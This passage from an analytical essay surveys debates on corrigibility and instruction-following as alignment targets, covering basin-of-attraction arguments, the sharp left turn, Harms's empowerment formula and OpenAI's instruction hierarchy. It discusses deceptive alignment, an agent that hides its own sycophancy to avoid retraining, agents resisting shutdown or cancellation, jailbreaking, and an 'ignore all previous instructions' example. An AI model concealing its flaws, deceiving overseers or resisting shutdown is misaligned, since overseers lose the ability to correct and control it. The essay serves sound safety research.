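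He also explained how an agent could reason its way out of the basin by asking the wrong question. Suppose its best guess is that the user has values V. If it asks which behaviour is best according to V, the answer may include stopping the user from interfering, because the user would get in the way if V were wrong. It should instead ask what to do given that V is only its best guess, which leaves it a reason to learn more and to let the user object.

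This reply fits Christiano's definition of intent alignment, under which an agent can misunderstand its operator and still be aligned. But an agent that is bad at modelling people may also fail to recognise when it is taking control away from them. Suppose it describes two flights in a way that steers the traveller to one of them. Whether this is manipulation depends on what the traveller would consider a fair description. Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. The off button is a favourable example for Christiano because hardly anyone disagrees about what pressing it means.

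### Staying corrigible while learning

Byrnes, who proposed the agent that weighs its goal against human control, disputes the second step because developers have no perfect way to measure corrigibility. Corrigibility depends partly on the motive behind an action, which is hard to measure. He accepts that training steadily improves whatever it measures, such as a language model's predictions, and that training with a perfect measure of corrigibility would make a system corrigible and keep it so.

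Without a way to measure corrigibility, the agent has to monitor itself. It must understand what corrigibility is, want to be corrigible, and know itself well enough to notice when it is becoming less so. Learning and reflection keep changing the agent, and a change could damage any of these three.

Byrnes illustrates this with an agent that adopts its supervisor's attitudes to people and things. The agent reads about psychology and realises how devastated the supervisor would be if anything happened to her best friend. It begins to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what it would do if the supervisor ever tried to hurt the friend. An instinct that seemed entirely corrigible now leads it to resolve to help the supervisor in every case except that one, so it is no longer fully corrigible.

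Rohin Shah replied that any goal can drift like this. An agent built to make money might decide that it would work better if it enjoyed its work, change itself accordingly, and end up working without pay. Shah also disagreed that corrigibility is unlikely to last because an agent can drift in so many directions. An intelligent agent chooses many of its own changes, and a single motive could lead it to reject all the bad ones. Similarly, most of the glasses in a house are intact even though most ways of handling a glass would break it.

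Another participant distinguished two claims that the basin metaphor combines. The first is that a fully corrigible agent will stay corrigible because it notices and corrects its errors. The second is that a partly corrigible agent will help make itself fully corrigible. Shah's reply supports the first claim better than the second, since an agent with an incomplete idea of corrigibility may see nothing wrong with a change that its idea doesn't cover. Shah is right that drift threatens every goal, but Christiano's argument was supposed to make corrigibility an exception. Byrnes's agent could have told its supervisor about the friend before it made its resolution, but afterwards it had a reason not to.

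Deceptive alignment is a separate worry. One critic imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do and 1% on checking whether it is still in training. Christiano answered that such an agent isn't in the basin, and he hoped that adversarial training and tools for inspecting models would catch it. His answer keeps the definition of the basin consistent, but developers who see only good behaviour can't tell whether their model is in it.

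### Whether corrigibility is unnatural

Yudkowsky thinks that a nearly corrigible agent would instead tend to become less corrigible. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he calls corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", which means reasoning that chooses actions for their outcomes. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, from the website for his book with Nate Soares, illustrates the conflict with the old example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

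Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might make the system give that answer on familiar problems, but a system that has learned how addition works will probably drop the exception on problems far from its training. He grants that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but doubts that a model would find it from human-labelled examples.

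Christiano shares the intuition that corrigibility has a simple core, and he put the chance of a clean concept that people could state in advance at roughly 50%. Yudkowsky worries that a smarter agent would reconsider the principle and draw extreme conclusions from it, but Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons rather than be one principle it weighs among others.

The arithmetic comparison doesn't fit every agent. The sum 222 + 222 = 555 is false whatever anyone wants, so an agent that gets better at arithmetic becomes more likely to reject it. Stopping on request is a mistake only if the agent cares about something the shutdown would prevent. An act-based agent has no such concern, so better reasoning would give it no error to correct. The comparison works much better for a model that has learned to care about finishing long tasks, and developers increasingly train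 models on such tasks.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this pressure might arise in training. An agent that learns to be effective will learn to protect itself from damage. Even a corrigible agent should take shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would fry its circuits. But if it learns a general habit of guarding its mind against outside interference, that habit will also push it to resist its developers. Harms considers this perhaps the best argument against his own proposal, but in 2024 he knew of no published experiment demonstrating the effect. The shutdown tests on language models are only a partial substitute, because they measure how finished models behave, not whether becoming more competent weakened a disposition the models already had.

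### Making corrigibility the only goal

Harms accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism and concludes that developers should train for corrigibility alone. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would value its own survival only as a way of keeping those people in control.

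If asked for coffee, Harms's agent would confirm what kind the person wanted, check that nobody would mind, and then do as instructed. It would prefer actions that people can understand and reverse, and would point out possible flaws in its own design. It would also build a bioweapon if its principal insisted, after checking repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest weakness of the plan, which depends on finding principals who are wise and hard to corrupt.

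Harms gives two reasons to expect that an agent slightly short of corrigible would be tolerable. Corrigibility is a simpler idea than human values, so training has a better chance of capturing most of it. It is also one of the few goals that an agent won't protect from change. An agent that wants 60% paperclips and 40% staples will keep that mixture indefinitely, because dropping either desire would work against its current goals. A mostly corrigible agent will usually let its principal make it more corrigible. Harms compares training to throwing a marble onto a landscape of goals. The landscape is flat nearly everywhere, so the marble stays where it lands, but the ground around corrigibility slopes towards it.

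A nearly corrigible agent loses its tendency to correct itself if developers mix in other goals. If they aim for an agent that is equally corrigible and ethical, and it learns a slightly wrong version of ethics, it might deceive them to protect that version, for what it considers ethical reasons. Harms is also wary of Christiano's design, in which corrigibility follows from serving human preferences. An agent that put too much weight on happiness could see that reporting this error would lead to a correction that would make future people less happy by its own standard. By these criteria, Anthropic and OpenAI are both taking a risk, because they train corrigibility alongside many other values.

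Nobody has properly tested the proposal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed it. OpenAI's trait training included corrigibility, but as one of fifteen traits, and Harms warns against that kind of mixture.

### The flaws Harms acknowledged

In 2025 Harms withdrew part of the proposal, beginning with his mathematical definition of empowerment. In simplified form, the AI was to maximise

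E[v(f(u, v)) − v(f(u, u))]

Here u and v are two sets of values drawn independently from the same distribution. The outcome f(u, v) is what the AI brings about when a person holds values u but acts as someone with values v would, and v(...) scores an outcome according to v. The subtracted term was supposed to be a baseline, so that people would count as powerless if their choices made no difference.

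A small example shows the error. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. The preferred drink is worth 1, the other drink 0 and a poisoned drink −10. An AI that always serves what the person asks for averages 1 on the first term and 0.5 on the second, a difference of 0.5. Another AI can tell which drink the person prefers. It serves the drink if the request doesn't match the preference and poisons it if the two match. It averages −4.5 on the first term and −10 on the second, a difference of 5.5.

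The formula therefore favours the poisoner. People usually ask for what they want, so in practice this AI would nearly always serve poison. Harms concluded that an AI maximising his formula would have a reason to become incorrigible and ruin the world. Dropping the subtracted term removes this incentive, but he worries that an AI given an unclear request would then serve the most typical wishes, and might gather power until the person clarified. He now recommends keeping the formula only as a warning. As far as he could tell, none of the researchers who read the original had noticed the problem.

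His second correction is about how distance in the basin is measured. People call an agent nearly corrigible because of how it behaves, but training moves a model through the space of its parameters, where distances may be quite different. The nearest fully corrigible mind might have another architecture, so an agent could behave almost corrigibly and still have no path of small changes leading to full corrigibility. Larger changes might move the model out of the basin.

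The third correction came largely from conversations with other researchers, including Jeremy Gillen. Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. The shipbuilders soon fix the leaks and the drag, but the customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests can't show what that storm will do, so the builders need a theory of waves, rust and stress to know what to strengthen.

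Gillen's argument concerns faults that might appear only after an AI has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Developers can train away every fault that appears before then, but they won't know whether they removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Gillen thinks a cooperative AI doesn't help much because, like its developers, it can only guess about the future at that stage.

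A commenter asked why an agent couldn't warn its overseer once it had begun to notice problems but still wanted to help. Gillen conceded that this could sometimes happen. For example, an agent that defers to its overseer only while the overseer knows more than it does could report that the gap was closing. But Gillen expects many changes to be too quick for a warning, as when someone notices a habit and immediately decides to drop it. The commenter pointed out that people often take years to change their habits and tend to lose religious faith in stages.

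Gillen considers this route to corrigible AI almost certain to fail. That seems too confident, because the estimate rests on informal exercises in imagining faults that tests would miss. But the shipbuilding comparison does show that willingness to accept repairs is useful only if someone knows what needs repairing, which the basin argument leaves out. Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target available, but he now sees little hope of reaching it by trial and error without a much better theory of how minds work.

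*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) argues more formally that near misses can be tolerated. The agent has five scores, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower-weighted score can't outweigh a loss on a higher-weighted one. Nayebi proves that if the agent learns each score with a small average error and plans nearly optimally, the probability of a safety violation stays below a bound, even for agents that create other agents. The basin argument depends on this sort of result. But Gillen objects that the situations the agent meets in use will differ from those in training, and a small average error in training guarantees a small one in use only if the situations are alike.

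### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken values

Whereas the basin argument compares corrigibility with other goals, Soares compares alignment with capability and expects capability to generalise much further. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", in which some AI eventually becomes competent in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not extend as far.

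Soares compares AI training to human evolution, which gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire as stand-ins for the goal of leaving descendants. When humans became capable of abstract reasoning, they could have adopted that goal directly, but they invented condoms instead. Soares argues that capable minds converge on accurate ways of thinking because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to do it. They can use those abilities for many different ends, and he sees no comparable pressure towards the values their developers prefer. Yudkowsky similarly says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but not at goals that fit the training cases and diverge from the intended goals elsewhere.

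A 2026 essay on why alignment generalises poorly illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a model learns from a quirk in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with the digit 2. It later uses such an answer in a bridge design, and the simulated bridge behaves wrongly in a storm. The model looks for the error, finds it and learns to distrust the habit. Nobody has to supervise the correction, because the mistake interferes with what the model is trying to do.

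In the second, developers try to teach a model to be nice, but their raters sometimes give higher marks for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The model ends up valuing both things that seem nice and people's dependence on it. It may later notice its desire for that dependence. No bridge fails because of this desire, and the model can judge it only by its other desires. It might get rid of the sycophancy, but it might equally get rid of the niceness or blend the two into something new.

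Careless training also harms a model's capabilities less than its values. If a developer meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still become more knowledgeable. Mistakes in grading a model's conduct, however, teach it the wrong conduct.

The essay concedes that a model might want to have whatever values its trainers want it to have, which is the *de dicto* aim in Christiano's definition of intent alignment. For that model, a wrong value is a wrong belief about its trainers, and evidence can correct it, as it corrected the logarithm in the bridge example. But the essay argues that developers must first instil this desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires, and that nothing outside the model will repair it if they get it slightly wrong.

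### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge argued the reverse in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Judging whether an outcome is good is usually much easier than bringing it about, just as most people can recognise a fine painting but few can paint one. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a great deal about them from ordinary text. On this view, a model in an unfamiliar situation should know what people would want well before it can achieve it.

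Millidge's argument gives strong reason to think a model will understand what people want, but weaker reason to think it will act on that understanding. Soares says in advance that skill at answering moral questions wouldn't reassure him, since humans who learn about evolutionary fitness don't start to pursue it. Clymer and colleagues' early reward models, which often chose the $100 over the instruction, also suggest that a model that judges familiar cases well can apply the wrong standard in unusual ones. The argument would help most if training had already connected a model's actions to its understanding of what people want.

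Other critics reject the comparison with evolution. One replied to Soares that any successful method of alignment will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so the example of humans can't show which methods will fail. Another observed that evolution selected behaviour directly, whereas some AI designs learn a model of the world and a reward separately and then plan with both. Such an AI could test a plan in imagined situations it never met in training. This critic thought this would make alignment generalise better, but not nearly well enough.

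Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the dispute and considers a further objection from Quintin Pope. Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more knowledge. Language models already absorb human knowledge on that scale, so he expects no comparable jump. Byrnes answers that progress also requires selecting good ideas and building on them without limit. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. It has since proved several, so the growth in capability that Soares predicted looks more plausible now, but the proofs are not evidence about what happens to a model's values.

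Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision, and these do explain a good deal of it. While people check a model's work and correct its conduct, they can supply the feedback on values that the physical world doesn't. A model that learns by itself for a long time still gets feedback on its beliefs, but it gets none on its values unless it asks, and whether it asks depends on whether it is corrigible.

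### An agent that notices its own flattery

Suppose the flight-booking agent is helpful and slightly sycophantic. A traveller proposes a 35-minute connection through a busy airport, and the agent calls it a smart choice. Later, while reviewing its records, the agent notices that it praises risky plans because travellers like the praise. It could tell its developers, who would train the tendency away.

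If helping and receiving praise are separate goals, the agent may prefer to keep quiet. Say that it values a future at

0.9 × help + 0.1 × praise

and that flattery currently costs it a little helpfulness, so help is 0.95 and praise is 1. Its present situation is worth 0.955. After a correction, help would be 1 and praise 0, which is worth 0.9, so it doesn't report the fault. It would do so only if flattery had reduced its help below about 0.89. On these assumptions a serious fault gets corrected and a mild one survives, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a basin. The agent is close to the intended values, but nothing pulls it the rest of the way.

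Agents with other motives would behave differently:

| What the agent wants | What it does when it notices the flattery |
|---|---|
| To do what travellers want | Stops, if it concludes that they would rather hear about the risk, but has no particular reason to tell its developers |
| To be truthful | Admits the fault if someone asks |
| To please its developers | Confesses if it expects credit for confessing, and plays the fault down if it expects annoyance |
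| To keep its developers able to correct it | Reports the fault promptly, even if it isn't sure that it is one |

An agent will reliably report a fault in its motives only if it already wants its developers to know about its motives and to be free to change them, including motives it would rather keep. This desire must be stronger than its desire for praise, and it must still be active in the situation where the agent notices the fault. The agent must also recognise flattery as something its developers would care about. If these conditions hold, Christiano's argument works, and the agent's other values can be somewhat off target without much harm. But if the desire is missing or too weak, the agent has no other reason to strengthen it. The basin of attraction may therefore be narrow for this fault, even if it is broad for most others.

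Developers could test directly whether a model wants its flaws corrected. They could train a model to be corrigible but also mildly inclined to flatter, show it transcripts of its own conversations, and count how often it reported the flattery unprompted. The test would be most informative if the developers had already told the model how much they liked its warmth, because a model that only wanted to please them would then have a reason to say nothing.

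## Whether following intent is enough in new situations

Even an agent that reliably tries to follow intent may have no clear intent to follow in a new situation. The person who gave the instruction may never have considered what is now happening, two people with authority over the agent may want different things, or someone may change their mind halfway through the work. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, would probably still choose instruction-following over human values as the target for the first very capable AI systems, though he has also published a detailed list of the problems with this target.

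### An easier target than human values

Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* calls the target "do what I mean and check" and compares the AI to a good employee. When asked to prepare some reports for the first time, this employee confirms which reports the boss means, when they will be ready and where the figures will come from. When asked to raise sales of one product, the employee doesn't do it by taking customers from another. Even when certain that the boss needs a holiday, the employee asks before changing the boss's schedule for the month.

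Herd's agent could know that the boss wanted a holiday and still wait for an instruction, whereas the agents in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning act on what they infer the human wants.

Herd gives several reasons why instruction-following is an easier target. Developers don't have to settle ethics before launch, which matters because nobody knows how to specify what a powerful AI should do in the far future. Even an exact copy of present-day human morality might produce a future people wouldn't want. Developers can also question an instruction-following system while it is still fairly weak. They can tell it to be honest about its goals, ask how it would interpret various commands, and have it predict the results of any major action before it acts. If the answers are worrying, they can order it to stop and retrain it.

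This plan requires a system that at least roughly tries to do as it's told, since asking it questions is of little use if its answers are deceptive. It also requires time to ask those questions, and Herd assumes that months or years will separate near-human AI from superhuman AI. He thinks pausing development would probably be wiser than pursuing either target.

When Herd wrote *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy but more confident that developers would try it, because it is close to what they already do and lets them stay in control. He argues that human values are a harder target than instruction-following, which could be true even if both are too hard.

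### An instruction that doesn't cover the case

Suppose a traveller asks the flight-booking agent for the cheapest ticket to London. The airline offers a discount to anyone travelling to a funeral and asks them only to tick a box. The traveller isn't going to a funeral and has never heard of the discount. An agent that took the instruction literally would tick the box.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to interpret instructions in light of what users, developers, third parties and OpenAI itself plausibly want. The airline is a third party here. If a user's goals are unclear and the model is taking actions in the world, it should err on the side of caution and limit irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In one example, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and OpenAI recommends that the model suggest archiving them instead, so that the user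 can recover any that turn out to matter.

The model also shouldn't start projects of its own when instructions leave something open. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, it can suggest ways to approach the colleague, but it should never contact them on its own initiative.

Asking the user resolves many of these cases, but an agent that makes thousands of bookings overnight can't ask about every unexpected discount. OpenAI also warns that constant requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. So the agent has to decide some cases itself.

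### Two principals who disagree

When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models use a hierarchy. In the 2025 version, it has five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Instructions from developers, meaning businesses that build products on the model.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, such as those on style, which the context alone can override.

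The model collects every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with a higher level, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. Text in web pages, files and tool results has no authority unless someone higher up has delegated it.

Following intent works well when the principals are at different levels. For example, a company that runs a maths tutoring service tells the model to give hints but not full solutions. If a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model keeps giving hints. If an employer limits fares to £300 and a traveller asks for a £450 flight, the model keeps to the limit. The higher principal's unstated wishes count too, so the assistant in a recipe app should decline to discuss sports news even if the developer never mentioned sport.

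The hierarchy is less helpful when two people at the same level disagree. Suppose two colleagues are planning a trip together, and the first asks for an evening flight and the second then asks for a morning one. If the agent mechanically applied the rule that later messages override earlier ones, it would choose the morning flight just because the second colleague wrote last. That rule makes sense when one person changes their mind, but it is arbitrary here. The agent should ask the colleagues to agree on a time, but it has to infer this from the purpose of the conversation, because the hierarchy ranks neither colleague above the other.

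Herd raises the same problem for a powerful AI that answers to a group. He also asks who should take over if the principal dies, and how the AI would recognise an impostor. He has no good solutions but doubts that this would stop anyone from building such a system.

He is more worried about jailbreaking, where someone writes a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. In 2025 he saw no clear trend towards models really resisting it. Training that puts more weight on following instructions could make the problem worse, because the model might also become more obedient to people with no authority over it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar weakness in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, where it obeyed its trusted operator's requests but also most of the planted ones.

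Even with a hierarchy, Herd points out, the AI might faithfully carry out instructions from the person at the top that are foolish, malicious or accidentally catastrophic. He expects this danger to grow as more people control powerful systems, because such systems would probably give an advantage to whoever attacked first. He therefore thinks it is important that few people control them, and he sees early government control as the only realistic way to achieve that.

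### A new instruction during a long task

Suppose the agent is booking flights for 40 employees and has bought 25 tickets when the organiser cancels the trip. The new instruction clearly replaces the old one, but the agent also has to be willing to accept it.

Herd thinks current training may discourage this, because it rewards a model for fulfilling the last instruction it received. An agent that cares most about fetching the coffee can't fetch it if someone changes its goal or switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent both.

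Whether training produces this agent depends on the training tasks. If every task has one instruction from start to finish, "complete the task you were given" and "do whatever the current instruction asks" earn the same reward, so the training is ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun. Developers can add tasks in which a second message cancels the first, and grade the model on the second. They may need a fair number of these tasks, because an agent that ignores cancellations would lose little reward by failing a few.

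These tasks still wouldn't expose an agent that obeys every cancellation it reads but would prefer not to receive any. Developers would need tasks in which the agent could delay or hide the message, and a grader that could detect this. The coding agents that Biyani and colleagues tested readily accepted cancellations, which is evidence against a general reluctance in current models, but the tests didn't cover attempts to block them.

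Herd proposes making the agent value the next instruction above the current one, perhaps by attaching a standing instruction to every request. This creates a problem, because an agent that has shut down can't accept more instructions. He therefore puts shutdown at the top of the agent's priorities.

| What the agent puts first | Response to a different task | Response to a shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
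| Finishing the last instruction | Resists, because the first task would go unfinished | Resists for the same reason |
| Accepting the next instruction | Switches | Resists, because it could accept no further instructions |
| Shutting down if told to, then accepting the next instruction, then finishing the last one | Switches | Shuts down |

Herd admits that the ranked list feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that current models are fairly good at ranking several goals. Palisade Research's shutdown tests offer some support for this, since Grok 4 nearly always complied once the prompt ranked the shutdown instruction above all others. However, an agent with the full list would still prefer not to receive a shutdown order, because shutting down would end its chance to follow later instructions. It would obey the order if given one, but might try to stop the principal from giving it. Herd suggests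 adding instructions against coercing the principal, which would also have to cover subtler ways of preventing the order.

Under principles that OpenAI added in September 2025, the model and the user agree before a long task on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must check back. Every agreement includes a time limit, after which the model stops until the user approves a new one. The model may not go beyond the agreement even for the user's benefit, and any other agents it uses must also obey an order to stop. Before taking an irreversible step, it should prepare for a sudden shutdown, for instance by recording what it has done and how to undo it.

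That record would be useful to the organiser of the cancelled trip. An agent told only to stop doesn't know whether to return the 25 tickets it has already bought, and some of them may be worth keeping for another journey. So a change of intent can leave a new gap in the instructions.

### Whether filling the gaps requires values

A commenter on Herd's 2025 post argued that instruction-following can't deal with harm to other people. In the commenter's view, training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it something like a reflex, which clever prompts can get around, and as AI becomes more capable, the ways a request could hurt someone will outgrow any list of forbidden actions. The commenter concluded that a model has to think through and weigh the consequences for others, and that it needs human values to do so. Herd agreed that it would need a good understanding of those values. But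 he had assumed that developers would rank instructions above the model's moral judgement, because otherwise they would risk losing the ability to correct it.

In another forum discussion, a participant who appears to work on the Model Spec defended a broader idea of intent, one that covers everyone authorised to instruct the model, including the company that writes its policies. On this view, a model follows intent when it refuses a request because a policy forbids it, or when it resolves a conflict according to the hierarchy. The participant still thought values were important, because no set of policies can cover every case. Someone else replied that the gaps need only common sense, because understanding any request already involves a reasonable guess about what the person wants, whether or not people call such guesses "human values".

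These views differ on the funeral discount. A model whose only aim is to do what its principals would want should tick the box if it has good evidence that the traveller would be happy to cheat and nobody with more authority would object. A model that values honesty wouldn't tick it. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, the model should assume that users have a weak preference for kindness and the pursuit of truth "unless given evidence to the contrary". An agent can therefore use common sense to work out what the traveller wants and still have no reason to care about the airline.

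A company can close this gap by prohibiting deception of third parties, which makes honesty part of the company's intent. The remaining disagreement is about harms that neither the user nor the company foresaw. To predict what its principals would say about those harms, a model would need to understand human values. The commenter on Herd's post is probably right that this understanding isn't enough when the harm falls on outsiders and the principals wouldn't mind. For most other gaps, such as whether to archive or delete an email, a good guess about what the user wants is enough.

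Another participant in the forum discussion questioned whether a fixed policy counts as intent at all. Corrigibility means people can overrule an AI after it has started work. If no later message can change a rule, the rule is a specification of the AI's values, even if it is called an instruction. OpenAI's root rules fit this description. In the 2025 version, the model follows the edition it trained on and ignores any later one. Ignoring later editions protects the model against impostors, but it also means nobody can correct a mistaken root rule in the middle of a task, although OpenAI can still change the rules by retraining the model.

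### Rules and judgement at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it gives its models many explicit rules instead of just telling them to be helpful and safe. A capable model can solve a maths problem, but intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade off competing values. If "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, the model would set its own limits, and people would have no way to debate them. Written rules also let outsiders tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice.

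OpenAI gives its models relatively few hard rules, and most of them are prohibitions. Many of its other rules are defaults. Context alone can change a default about tone, but the model departs from a default such as truthfulness only if a user explicitly asks. For decisions that no rule settles, OpenAI gives the model a list of considerations, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the task.

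OpenAI is wary of giving models further goals. It aims to benefit humanity, but says this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The 2025 version also prohibits models from seeking revenue for OpenAI, acquiring resources for their own sake, or appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality. For instance, a model that discovered fraud shouldn't report it to the authorities on its own initiative.

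Anthropic relies more on the model's own values. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith rank ethics above helpfulness and allow the model to refuse abhorrent work, but not to undermine efforts to correct it. In the funeral case, Claude's values should therefore give it a reason not to lie to the airline, while a model built to OpenAI's 2025 rules would depend on its instructions and policies for one.

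In new situations, a model that has learned to leave moral questions to its principals might stay indifferent when they overlook a serious harm, while a model with its own ethics might act on them when its developers would have wanted it to defer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* found that explaining values carried over better than examples of good behaviour alone. This is encouraging for the approach of giving models their own ethics, but the experiments didn't compare it with OpenAI's approach.

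OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to Anthropic. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a new version organised around values. Under this version, models should use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The hierarchy of instructions now comes under faithfulness to human intent. A new passage covers how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what a person wants. The new version also includes a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定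 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the main features of the 2025 approach probably still apply. He criticised many of the new examples because several considerations all support the same answer, which gives the model little guidance for difficult cases. CoinRun had the same problem, since an example can't teach a model whether to be literal-minded, a grade-seeker or an honest assistant if all three would give the recommended reply. The conversation between the two colleagues would be more useful, because a model that just obeyed the latest message would get it wrong.

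### Intent as a first step

Herd sees instruction-following as an interim step that only has to work well enough for people to use an obedient AI to help solve the harder problem of giving an AI good values. The commenter on his post liked this plan but thought values would be needed sooner, perhaps combined with instruction-following.

The case for this order is that people can recover from mistakes more easily. An AI given slightly wrong values may resist having them corrected, but people can replace a bad instruction to an instruction-following AI as long as it accepts the new one. Herd's first problem therefore matters most to the plan, because an AI that resisted new instructions would lose its main advantage over one with fixed values.

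One objection is that what a model is first trained to do may affect what it can learn later. Experiments in *Model Spec Midtraining* and in Brown and Young's mazes suggest that early training can have lasting effects. A model that had thoroughly learned to do as it was told might treat later training in ethics as one more instruction. It would then behave ethically because its principals wanted it to, and stop if they wanted something else.

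This objection is more serious if developers continue with the same model. If they train a new model from the start, the obedient one influences it only indirectly, such as by writing training data or grading responses. The objection also applies to training values first, since early mistakes in those could persist too. It is therefore a better argument for testing what survives each stage of training than for training either obedience or values first.

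The stepping-stone plan also assumes a simpler training target than the one developers use. Herd notes that they train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, all on top of learning to predict text. He expects these aims to compete once models have lasting memories. A model that thinks about how to interpret its goals and remembers its conclusions is in effect changing those goals. If the flight-booking agent decides after one unhappy trip that travellers value rest more than money, and saves this as a rule, it will apply the rule to later travellers who asked only for a low fare. Herd thinks that a model trained only to follow instructions would probably settle on that as a stable goal, but that the result of training for a mixture of aims is much harder to predict. He doubts that developers will make corrigibility the only goal, though he thinks this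 would avoid both the unpredictability and the reluctance to accept new instructions, but not jailbreaking or misuse.

Even if the first step succeeds, the people in charge may be reluctant to take the second, which is to ask an obedient AI to help build one with good values of its own. Herd observes that instruction-following appeals to developers partly because it keeps them in control. An AI with good values of its own might refuse some of their orders.
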